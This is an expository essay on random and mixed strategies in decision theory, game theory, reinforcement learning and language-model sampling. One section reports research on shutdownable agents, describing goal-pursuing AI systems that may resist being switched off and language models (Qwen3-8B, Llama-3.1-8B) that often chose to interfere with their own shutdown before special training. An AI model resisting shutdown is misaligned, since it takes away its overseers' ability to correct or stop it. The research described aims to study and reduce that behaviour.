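# Randomised strategies and unpredictability in models of rational machine agents

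## Random choice, unpredictable choice and rational choice: the basic terms

A randomised strategy leaves part of a choice to chance. A goalkeeper who tosses a coin to pick a side uses one, and so does a language model that draws its next word from a weighted list of candidates. The theory of such strategies comes from decision theory, which studies how a single agent should choose, and game theory, which studies agents whose results depend on one another's choices. Both fields now matter to engineers, who have to decide whether the actions of a machine that acts on its own should ever depend on a random number. The people around the machine will also want to know how well they can predict what it does.

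Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, traces the modern arguments for random choice to Émile Borel's work on games in 1923, W. R. Thompson's on learning by trial and error in 1933, and Ronald Fisher's on the design of experiments in 1935. Bayesians resisted all three arguments. They hold that a rational agent assigns probabilities to whatever it is unsure of and then takes the option with the best average result.

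### Actions, outcomes and policies

An agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. An action is one of those options. A state is a way the world might be, and the agent may not know which state is the actual one when it chooses. The action and the state together determine the outcome, and a utility is a number that measures how good that outcome is for the agent.

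Icard uses the case of a driver who comes to a stop sign at an empty junction. The driver can stop or skip the sign, and a patrol officer either is or is not watching. Say that an officer is there one time in ten, that a ticket costs 20 units of utility, and that stopping costs 1.1 units in time, fuel and wear on the brakes. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, for an action a and states s with probabilities p(s), it is

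EU(a) = Σ p(s) · U(a, s).

Skipping has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 0 = −2, and stopping has a utility of −1.1 whether or not anyone is watching. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always takes an action with the highest expected utility, so it stops.

Most agents choose more than once, so they need a rule and not just an action. A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it can distinguish. It cannot depend on differences the agent cannot detect, so a driver who cannot see behind the hedge cannot follow the policy "stop only if an officer is there".

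### One draw beforehand, or a new draw each time

A delivery robot meets two forks in a corridor, one after the other, and can turn left or right at each. At the second fork it remembers which way it turned at the first. A deterministic policy, or pure strategy, fixes one action for each situation. The robot has three possible situations: the first fork, the second fork after a left turn, and the second fork after a right turn. With two options in each, there are eight deterministic policies, though they produce only four different routes.

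An agent can randomise before play or during it. A mixed strategy is one random draw, made before play, among complete deterministic plans. For example, a robot might toss a coin in the depot, then turn left twice if it lands heads and right twice if it lands tails. A stochastic policy, which game theorists call a behavioural strategy, makes a fresh random draw among actions at each decision, so a robot could toss a new coin at every fork.

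| How the robot chooses | Left, left | Left, right | Right, left | Right, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic: always left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed: one toss in the depot, then the same side twice | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Stochastic: a new toss at each fork | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Under either kind of tossing, the robot turns left half the time at each fork. However, a thief who knows the robot's strategy and sees the first turn can predict the second if the robot tossed in the depot, but not if it tosses again. The terms confuse people because engineers and game theorists use different ones. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, point out that what control theorists call a randomised policy is a behavioural strategy in game theory, not a mixed one.

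In 1953 the mathematician Harold Kuhn proved that, for an agent with a good enough memory, the two methods in the table can produce the same results. The robot can reproduce the effect of the depot toss by tossing at the first fork instead and repeating the same turn at the second. It can do the same for any mixed strategy by choosing suitable probabilities at each fork. Suppose that the robot's draw in the depot picks "left, left" with probability 1/2, "left, right" with probability 1/4 and "right, right" with probability 1/4. To match this, the robot turns left at the first fork with probability 3/4. After a left turn it goes left again with probability 2/3, because "left, left" accounts for two thirds of the probability of starting left. After a right turn it always goes right. The first route then comes up with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, and the other two with probability 1/4 each.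 Conversely, a robot that tosses afresh at each fork could get the same result by drawing one of the four routes in the depot, each with probability 1/4.

Kuhn's theorem generalises this. If an agent has perfect recall, meaning it never forgets what it knew or did, mixed and behavioural strategies produce the same outcome probabilities. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) adds that this holds whatever strategies the other players use. Most textbooks stop at this half of the theorem. In *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, Foo and Schipper (2025) recall that Kuhn also proved the converse, that a game must have perfect recall if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural one. They observe that nearly all of game theory assumes perfect recall and often relies on the theorem too. Machines with small memories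 lack perfect recall, so the equivalence can fail for them.

### Randomness and unpredictability

To randomise is to make an action depend on a chance device instead of on a reason for that action. This is different from being unpredictable, though people tend to confuse the two because they often randomise to be unpredictable. Three machines illustrate the difference. Each prints "heads" or "tails" once a second, and prints heads half the time.

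The first machine fires single photons at a half-silvered mirror and prints heads when the photon passes through and tails when it bounces off. According to standard quantum physics, an observer who knows the program, the wiring and every earlier result cannot predict the next one with better than 50% accuracy, but someone who can read the detector just before the machine prints knows what the result will be.

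The second machine runs a pseudorandom number generator, which *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes as a deterministic algorithm whose numbers behave like random draws for practical purposes. The generator starts from a short number, the seed, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. Without the seed, this pseudorandom sequence is hard to tell from a random one. Someone who has the program and the seed, and knows how many numbers the machine has used, can predict every toss, but other observers can only guess if the generator is good and the seed is long. A seed of only 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values, and an observer who knows the program and has recorded sixty tosses can use a computer to try them all. Unpredictability therefore depends on how much computing the observer can do. The strictest uses, such as cryptography, require output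 that no feasible computation can predict, and Icard noted in 2019 that the existence of suitable methods depended on unproven conjectures.

The third machine alternates between heads and tails. Anyone who knows the rule and has seen one toss can predict the rest, and most people would guess the rule within a few seconds. An observer who knows only that half of the results are heads can predict this machine no better than they can predict the photons.

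Counting heads does not distinguish the three machines. Counting pairs identifies the third, which never prints two heads in a row, but a machine that repeats heads, heads, tails, tails would also pass that test. Icard gives an eight-result pattern, HHHTHTTT, in which every sequence of three results appears equally often when a machine repeats the pattern. Anyone who has worked out one of these patterns can predict it completely, so equal proportions are weak evidence of unpredictability.

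Randomness concerns how a choice comes about. A choice is unpredictable to a particular observer if that observer cannot foresee it, given what the observer knows and can compute. Either can occur without the other. The second machine involves no chance, yet almost nobody can predict its choices. A chance device that gives heads 99 times in 100 is as random in how it works as the photons are, but someone who always guesses heads will be right 99 per cent of the time. A policy is also distinct from the action it produces. An observer who knows that a penalty taker will toss a fair coin to pick a side knows the whole policy, but still does not know which way the ball will go.

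The quality a chance device needs depends on its use. A device used to fool an opponent must be unpredictable to that opponent, while one used to assign patients to a treatment only needs to have no connection with the patients' traits. For some tasks, Icard says, it is enough to check whether the second hand of a clock shows an odd or an even number.

### Markov decision processes

Engineers often train machines by reward, which is called reinforcement learning, and their standard model of the task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the present state and action, and rewards, which are numbers the agent receives at each step (Ding, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). "State" has a slightly different sense here than in the stop sign example, because the agent sees the present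 state before it acts and its actions help to bring about the next one. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Usually a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The agent's goal is the policy with the highest expected total reward, which makes this expected-utility maximisation with total reward as the utility.

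Chance can enter this model in two places, the transition probabilities and the policy. If the robot's wheels slip one time in ten and carry it down the wrong corridor, the slipping is part of the transition probabilities, and it happens even if the policy is entirely deterministic. The policy is stochastic only if the robot itself chooses among its actions at random.

### How a language model draws its words

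Language models make pseudorandom draws more often than any other machines. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program then uses a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1 to pick a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

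Temperature is a setting that spreads out or concentrates those probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case, a customer-service program with only four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
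|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

As the temperature falls towards 0, nearly all of the probability collects on the top token. At a setting of exactly 0, programs take that token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. As the temperature rises without limit, all tokens become equally likely. At any temperature above 0, even an absurd token has some chance of being drawn, and a longer text is more likely to contain one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which implausible tokens share 3 per cent of the probability at each step, so a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one. Many programs therefore exclude the least likely tokens before they draw.

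Users cannot always choose the temperature. Real Python, a site for programmers, reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 for models newer than Claude Opus 4.6. A temperature of 0 removes the random draw, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that it does not guarantee identical answers in practice.

In the terms used above, a model that samples its tokens follows a stochastic policy. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and each action takes a new draw. The draws come from a pseudorandom generator, however, and Hydari and Iqbal stress that fixing the seed, the model, the text and the computing conditions also fixes the output. A program that picks its seed at random before it starts has in effect chosen one complete deterministic plan out of very many, which is a mixed strategy. As with the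 second machine, whether its words are predictable depends on who has the seed.

### When chance might be worth having

If the driver at the stop sign lets a fair coin decide, the expected utility is the average of −1.1 and −2, or −1.55, which is worse than stopping. If a ticket cost 11 instead of 20, both options would have an expected utility of −1.1, and so would the coin toss. On the Bayesian picture, chance has a place almost only in such ties, where an agent may toss a coin but any other way of breaking the tie would work as well. The game theorist Robert Aumann, whom Icard quotes, found it hard to accept that "serious people would base important decisions on the flip of a coin".

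Yet engineers routinely add random numbers to their programs, often with better results. AlphaZero, the Go program, randomises which moves it explores. Game theorists recommend mixed strategies for penalty kicks, where only random play on both sides gives a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Ties are too rare to explain all these uses. If these practices are rational, randomising must sometimes be strictly better, not merely permissible. The question is how those cases differ from the driver's.

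## Why an expected-utility maximiser never needs to randomise

Tossing a coin left the driver at the stop sign worse off than simply stopping. The same holds for every agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its options and however it weights the coin. Suppose that the agent lets a chance device pick action aᵢ with probability rᵢ. This random combination of actions is a mixture, and its expected utility is

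EU(mixture) = Σₛ p(s) Σᵢ rᵢ U(aᵢ, s) = Σᵢ rᵢ EU(aᵢ).

Reordering the sums in a mixture's expected utility shows that it is a weighted average of the expected utilities of its actions. An average cannot be higher than the highest number in it, so no mixture beats the best action in it. If any action in the mixture is worse than the best one, the mixture is worse too, so the agent can randomise only among actions that tie for best.

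Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, gives the example of a traveller who can book a short trip with a tight connection or a longer, safer one. The first flight is late one time in five, and a traveller on the short trip then misses the connection. Suppose the short trip is worth 1 if the first flight is on time and 0 if it is late. The long trip is worth 0.9 if the first flight is late, because the traveller feels clever, and 0.7 if it is on time, because they regret their caution.

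| Booking | No delay (0.8) | Delay (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trip | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Long trip | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Fair coin | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Coin that picks the short trip nine times in ten | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.794 |

Weighting the coin further towards the short trip brings the result closer to 0.80, but it reaches 0.80 only if the coin always picks the short trip.

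Icard points out that the argument works for any convex measure of value, not just expected utility. A measure is convex if a mixture is never worth more than the weighted average of its parts. Anyone who thinks randomising can be strictly better must therefore value options in a non-convex way.

Zollman also describes mixing in terms of knowledge. An agent that chooses a mixture chooses to know less about its own act than it could. It makes no difference whether the agent tosses a coin or asks a friend to book one of two trips without saying which. Someone who has not yet thought about tomorrow's lunch is also unsure what they will do, but they are not randomising because they have not chosen to stay unsure. In classical decision theory, an agent should never give anything up to avoid free information, and Zollman argues that it should not go to any trouble to stay ignorant of its own act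 either. A traveller who tosses a coin between two equally good trips has no reason to regret the result. But if they strictly preferred the toss to the short trip and the coin picked the short trip, they would be in the odd position of wanting to toss again.

### What the proof depends on

The proof has four premises, and each can fail.

- The agent has a single probability for each state. A traveller who knows only that the chance of a delay is somewhere between 20 and 70 per cent has no single expected utility to maximise.
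- Value is linear in probabilities, so doubling the chance of an outcome doubles what it adds to the total. This is not true of an agent that cares about its worst case, or about how widely its results vary.
- The state does not depend on how the agent chooses. Icard's counterexample is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent learns the player's probabilities before moving. A player who always plays rock then loses every time, while one who plays all three equally often loses only a third of the time. A predictor that treats coin-tossers differently would also break this premise.
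- The agent can carry out every deterministic plan. A driver with no memory cannot follow the plan "skip every tenth stop sign".

The proof also leaves out the time and computation needed to find the best action. The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that more thinking could always replace randomness, but an agent may not have time for the extra thinking.

### Sequences of choices

Most machines make many choices in a row, but an agent still does not need to randomise in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor γ below 1. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) starts from the widest possible class of policies, in which the agent may use everything that has happened so far and randomise in any way. The narrowest class contains the stationary deterministic policies, under which the agent always takes the same action in the same state.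 Under the conditions above, at least one policy in the narrowest class is as good as any policy in the widest.

The proof uses the Bellman equation, which defines the value V(s) of being in state s:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The bracket adds the reward for action a to the discounted value of the states that action may lead to. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) set out the mathematics, which has three steps, in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*.

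1. The equation has exactly one solution. Take two guesses at V that differ by at most d in any state, and put each into the right-hand side. The results differ by at most γd, because the formula averages the guesses over the next states and then shrinks them by γ. Repeating this brings any two guesses together at the same point.
2. No policy has a higher value than this solution. An agent that randomises in some state gets a weighted average of the brackets for its actions, which cannot exceed the largest bracket. This is the argument about mixtures again, and it applies at every step, whatever the agent remembers. Rewards more than n steps away count for at most a constant times γⁿ, which shrinks to nothing as n grows.
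3. A deterministic policy reaches this value. In each state, let the agent take an action with the largest bracket. The value of this policy satisfies the Bellman equation with the agent's own action in place of the maximum. That equation also has only one solution, and V solves it.

One of Grand-Clément's examples has a start state, a good state with a reward of 1 and a bad state with a reward of 0. The agent always returns to the start from the good or the bad state. Suppose that action A leads from the start to the good state with probability 0.7, action B does so with probability 0.3, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The expected discounted total reward is 3.32 for an agent that always takes A, 1.42 for one that always takes B, and 2.37 for one that tosses a fair coin to choose between them at each visit to the start.

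If several actions tie for the highest expected utility, the agent may take any of them (*Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point*, 2026). Two tied actions in each of three states give eight optimal deterministic policies, and tossing a coin between the tied actions is also optimal. With infinitely many actions there may be no best one, but *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2023) shows that, under fairly general conditions, a stationary policy can come arbitrarily close to the optimum. Grand-Clément adds a practical reason to prefer deterministic policies. If a hospital used a randomised policy, doctors would have to explain to patients why a random number generator had helped choose their treatment.

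An agent that cannot see the state, but remembers everything it has seen and done, can treat that history as its state. AIXI, an idealised learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, does this. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to shorter programs, and revises the weights as evidence comes in. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but its policy is deterministic except where actions tie, because randomising cannot give a higher expected reward than the best single action.

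### Exploration

A learning program needs to explore, because if it always takes the option that has done best so far, it may never find a better one. Engineers often make it try other options at random, but it can also explore without randomising.

A diner will visit a restaurant twice more. The familiar dish is good 55 per cent of the time. The diner has never had the new dish and thinks every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, so the chance that the first plate is good is 50 per cent. With only one visit left, the diner should order the familiar dish. With two, they should try the new dish first, then order it again if it was good and switch to the familiar dish if it wasn't. A good first plate raises the chance of a good second one to 2/3, so this plan yields 0.5 × (1 + 2/3) + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108 good meals on average, while ordering the familiar dish twice yields 1.1.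 Tossing a coin to choose between the two plans would yield their average, 1.104.

A diner deciding whether to try an unfamiliar dish faces a bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. The general method for solving such problems is to treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state. Trying the dish then changes the state by changing the diner's beliefs, and the best plan weighs the information gained against the risk of a bad meal. This plan is called Bayes-optimal, and following it requires no randomisation.

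Finding the best plan may take a great deal of computing, though. With ten dishes and twenty visits there are about 10²⁶ possible sequences of orders and results, and Icard notes that solving sequential decision problems exactly is intractable in general. Thompson sampling, a rule from 1933, needs much less computing. The agent draws one success rate for each option at random from its beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw, so it chooses each option with the probability it assigns to that option being the best. The diner would try the new dish with probability 0.45 on the first visit and would average about 1.07 good meals over the two visits. That is worse than never exploring at all, but early mistakes matter less in longer problems, because the agent settles on the better dish as evidence builds up.

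A still cruder method is to choose the option that looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise. Belomestny and colleagues mention another use of noise, rewarding a program for randomness while it trains. This makes the optimisation smoother and lowers the risk that the program settles on a poor deterministic policy. In all these methods the randomness saves computation or makes up for a weak search method, and an agent that could work out the Bayes-optimal plan would not need it.

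### Ties

Buridan's ass stands halfway between two equal piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Leibniz denied that such perfect ties occur, and Montaigne thought that some small difference would always tempt us one way. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser disagreed in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). They used "choosing" to mean taking an option because something favours it, and "picking" for cases such as a shopper taking one of several identical tins of soup.

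Zollman argues that tossing a coin would not help Buridan's ass choose between two equally good piles of hay. An agent that is indifferent between two options is also indifferent between those options and any coin toss, fair or biased, that would decide between them. Allowing coin tosses therefore gives the agent infinitely many equally good options instead of two, and it still has to pick one. Zollman finds it puzzling that people want a fair coin in particular, since expected utility gives them no reason to.

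Ties are hardly a problem for a machine. When two options have equal expected utility, a program can take the first on the list, and it loses nothing by doing so if the four premises hold.

### Gaps in preference

An agent can be undecided without facing a tie. Suppose someone cannot decide between a teaching post in Leeds and a research post in Oslo. If the two were exactly tied, an extra £100 a year in Leeds would settle it. If the person still cannot decide with the extra £100, they have a preferential gap, meaning they neither prefer one post nor consider the two equally good. Preferences with such gaps are incomplete. A single utility function cannot represent them, because it gives every outcome a number and any two numbers can be compared.

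One common model gives an agent with incomplete preferences several utility functions. The agent prefers X to Y only if X has the higher expected utility on all of them. It still never prefers a random mixture to every option in it, because on each function the mixture's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the options' expected utilities. If the agent prefers neither Leeds nor Oslo to the other, it may usually toss a coin between them, but it may also choose Leeds outright.

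Randomising between options is not always permissible, though, even when each option is permissible on its own. Suppose a person has two utility functions, on which a job in Leeds scores 3 and 0, one in Oslo scores 0 and 3, and one in Ghent scores 2 and 2. The functions disagree about every pair of jobs, so the person has no preference between any two of them. But a fair coin toss between Leeds and Oslo has an expected score of 1.5 on each function, so the person prefers Ghent to the toss.

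### Agents trained to choose at random

Gaps of this kind might make AI systems easier to shut down. A system pursuing a goal may resist being switched off, because it can do nothing for the goal afterwards. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run lasts until shutdown. Such an agent would rather do its task well than badly in the time it has, but has no preference between a short run and a long one.

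Under a behavioural definition of preference, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. Part of the link between preference gaps and randomness therefore comes from the definition. An agent with a real preference gap that always took the first option listed would count as having a preference.

To produce random choice, they change the reward. The agent goes through the same small grid many times, collecting coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. On run i, a coin of value c earns

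λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of this length. Repeating a length therefore lowers the reward. Take two runs, two lengths and λ = 0.9, and suppose that the agent always collects all it can. Choosing the same length twice earns 1.949 in total and switching earns 2.054. But the researchers make sure that the agent cannot tell the first run from the second, so it cannot plan to switch. The best it can do is toss a fair coin each time, which earns 2.001 on average. Randomising is strictly better here because the premise that an agent can carry out every deterministic plan has failed, and the researchers made it fail on purpose.

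The randomness of an agent's choice of length is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means an even split between two lengths. In the main test, agents with the new reward scored 0.99 and ordinary agents scored 0.20. The new agents collected 90 per cent of the coins available in the length they had chosen, while the ordinary agents collected 94 per cent.

Those agents learned one grid at a time, but Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. With two training algorithms, these networks scored 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness, while ordinary networks scored 0. They also collected 74 per cent of the coins available for their chosen length, compared with 67 and 64 per cent for the ordinary networks. The researchers suspect that random choice kept the networks from learning the training grids too closely.

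Such an agent would be alarming if it also tossed a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues argue that it would not do this, because real-world actions only change the odds of shutdown at any given moment, and an agent that does not care how long it runs has no reason to give anything up to change those odds. They compare it to someone who is happy with any flavour of ice cream and lets a wheel decide, and who therefore would not bribe the shop to bias the wheel.

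A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests this on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one question, the model is writing a speech and has a 60 per cent chance of being shut down early, leaving a speech worth 4 points, and a 40 per cent chance of being shut down late, leaving one worth 9. It can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30 per cent, but the effort would lower the score by a point in either case. Interfering raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so an expected-score maximiser would do it, while an agent with the intended preferences would not.

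On questions like this, the new training reduced the average probability of interference from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. Before training, interference was the likelier answer on more than half of the questions for both models. Afterwards, it was the likelier answer on under 1 per cent for Qwen and on none for Llama. The training had offered only runs of fixed length, so the models had generalised to a new kind of choice. But the theory predicts that they should never interfere, and a model that samples its answers at these probabilities would still do so about a quarter of the time. Llama also became less likely to interfere when doing so would have improved its work regardless of when shutdown came, so some of its improvement may reflect a general tendency to avoid that option.

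Other proposals use incomplete preferences without random choice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) relies on lexicographic utilities, under which no gain at a lower priority level can make up for a loss at a higher one. A random mixture of options still cannot rank above every option in it, so an agent with these utilities does not need to randomise.

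Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent indifferent to length can forgo a lot of reward. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that splits its choices evenly collects 50.5 on average when it could have had 100, and the loss grows without limit as the long run gets richer. The coin-collecting scores don't reflect this loss, because they compare the agent only with the best it could do in the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but say that an agent trained to collect the most coins overall would prefer longer runs and might resist shutdown. If Thornley and colleagues are right about the real world, the agent would not choose at random there, but it would still forgo some reward. In the speech-writing question, it would settle for 6.0 points when it could have had 6.5.

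## Objectives that make randomising strictly better

An expected-utility maximiser gains nothing from randomising because it values a mixture of actions at the average of their values. Other agents value some mixtures above that average, and can strictly prefer a coin toss to every action the toss might select. Sometimes this is because chance helps the agent reach its goal, and sometimes it is only because a designer rewarded the agent for being random.

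### The worst case over a set of probabilities

A machine has to bet on whether the next ball from an urn will be red or black. A correct bet pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0. The machine knows only that the probability p of red lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), a rule that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on a formal footing in 1989, values each option at the lowest expected utility that any of the admissible probabilities would give it:

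V(a) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) · U(a, s),

where C is the set of probabilities that the agent takes seriously. A bet on red guarantees 0.3, because p may be 0.3. A bet on black also guarantees 0.3, because p may be 0.7. A fair coin that decides between the bets has an expected utility of ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ whatever p is, so it guarantees 0.5.

The coin helps because the two bets do badly at opposite ends of the range of p, so no value of p is bad for both. It doesn't help an agent that ignores probabilities and looks only at the worst outcome, since an agent that tosses the coin can still lose the bet and end up with 0.

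The best mixture need not be an even one. Take the traveller from the last section, and suppose that the chance of a delay lies between 20 and 70 per cent:

| Booking | If delays have a 20% chance | If delays have a 70% chance | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trip | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Long trip | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Fair coin | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Die that picks the short trip on a six | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

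The die beats both trips, but only by 0.01, and a fair coin is much worse than simply booking the long trip.

The same rule applies to an agent that is unsure how to weigh its values. If the person choosing between Leeds, Oslo and Ghent judges each option by the lower of its two scores, a coin toss between Leeds and Oslo is better than either job, though Ghent is better still. Zollman gives a similar case of a traveller torn between career and family.

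The statistician Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 that people have no reason to prefer a bet with known odds to a bet on an urn with unknown odds, because tossing a coin to choose the colour turns the unknown chance into an even one. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, replies that this depends on how the agent evaluates the toss. If the agent works out its chance of winning for each colour that could be drawn, the toss gives it an even chance every time. If it instead evaluates each side of the coin separately, heads gives it a bet on red and tails a bet on black, each with a guaranteed chance of only 0.3, so the average is also 0.3. Saito's formula gives the first calculation a weight δ between 0 and 1, so the toss is worth 0.5δ + 0.3(1 − δ), and the agent strictly prefers to toss unless δ is 0.

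Saito treats both views as legitimate and leaves the choice to the agent. Models of such choices often assume that the ball is drawn before the coin lands, an order that Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) find too restrictive. For a machine, though, the order probably matters less than whether anything that affects p can respond to the coin. If an opponent fills the urn after seeing the toss, they can make whichever bet the coin selects as bad as the range allows, so the toss guarantees only 0.3.

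### Robust control and infra-Bayesian agents

Engineers use the same rule when they do not trust their model of a machine's surroundings. In a robust Markov decision process, they replace the single list of transition probabilities with a set of possible lists and look for the policy with the best worst case.

Grand-Clément returns to the example with a good and a bad state, but now the agent does not know which action works. Either A always leads to the good state and B to the bad one, or the reverse. An agent that takes the same action on every visit to the start may never earn anything. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that tosses a fair coin on every visit expects a total of 2.37 in either case. But an agent with a memory needs only one visit to find out which action works. If it tosses a coin on the first visit and takes the right action from then on, it expects 4.29 in either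 case. Without the coin, it could try A first and switch if A fails, which guarantees 3.84. Most of the improvement therefore comes from learning, and the toss adds only 0.45.

Even a worst-case objective does not always give the agent a reason to randomise. Grand-Clément proves that a stationary deterministic policy is enough if the uncertainty about each action in each state is separate from all the rest. Suppose the agent has to bet on drawing red from one of two urns, and the chance of red in each lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Both chances could be 0.3 at once, so a coin toss between the urns guarantees no more than either bet. The toss helped in the one-urn case because a low chance for one bet meant a high chance for the other. When the uncertainty links actions within a state but not across states, the agent still needs no memory, but *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*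 (2025) notes that it may have to randomise. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and two actions, the best stationary policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, extends worst-case reasoning to agents that learn. It is meant for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right. Such an agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them and sets of possibilities where it does not, and it maximises its worst-case expected reward. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small working version in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

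In one test, the agent chose repeatedly between two slot machines. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism could change both probabilities at every step. The agent could randomise, but it always played the second machine, which guaranteed a payout probability of at least 0.4. Each probability could take any value in its range regardless of the other. Both could therefore be at their lowest together, so choosing between the machines with a fair coin would have guaranteed only 0.35.

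In another test, one machine gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, but in "risky" worlds the better machine also occasionally took away 1,000. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward an agent could expect than a player who knew everything about the world. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6 and a catastrophe rate of 4 per cent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well, but one that put the chance of a risky world at 1 per cent had a median regret of about 610 and a catastrophe rate of 65 per cent. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a regret of 39.6 because of its caution, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The infra-Bayesian agent randomised only to break ties, so none of these results depended on randomising.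 Some of the problems involving predictors that Aryal and colleagues tried do call for it.

### Risk-weighted utility

An agent can also know all the probabilities and still not weigh them in proportion. In the theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak published in 2013, the agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. With outcomes u₁ to uₙ in order from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is

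REU = u₁ + Σ r(probability of at least uᵢ) · (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 2.

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p, improvements count for less and the agent is risk-averse. If r(p) is larger than p, the agent seeks risk.

Zollman uses r(p) = √p and two acts. Act 1 gives −10 with probability 0.1 and 2 with probability 0.9. Act 2 gives 10 with probability 0.1 and −2 with probability 0.9.

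| Act | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 0.80 | −10 + 12√0.9 = 1.38 |
| Act 2 | −0.80 | −2 + 12√0.1 = 1.79 |
| Act 1 with probability 0.517, otherwise act 2 | 0.03 | 2.42 |

An ordinary maximiser takes act 1. Buchak's agent prefers act 2 to act 1, but likes a mixture better still. If x is the probability of act 1, the mixture is worth

−10 + 8√(1 − 0.1x) + 4√(0.1 + 0.8x) + 8√(0.1(1 − x)),

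which is highest when x is about 0.517. Compared with act 2, this mixture roughly halves the chance of winning 10, from 0.1 to 0.048. The square root shrinks much less, from 0.32 to 0.22. Meanwhile the chance of getting at least 2 rises from 0.1 to 0.51, and its weight rises from 0.32 to 0.72. The agent overweights small chances, so it gains by collecting several of them.

If r is convex, as p² is, a mixture is never worth more than the average of its parts. Under this theory, therefore, risk-seeking agents may want to randomise, whereas under Γ-maximin cautious agents may. Zollman concludes that there is no firm relationship between liking risk and liking to randomise.

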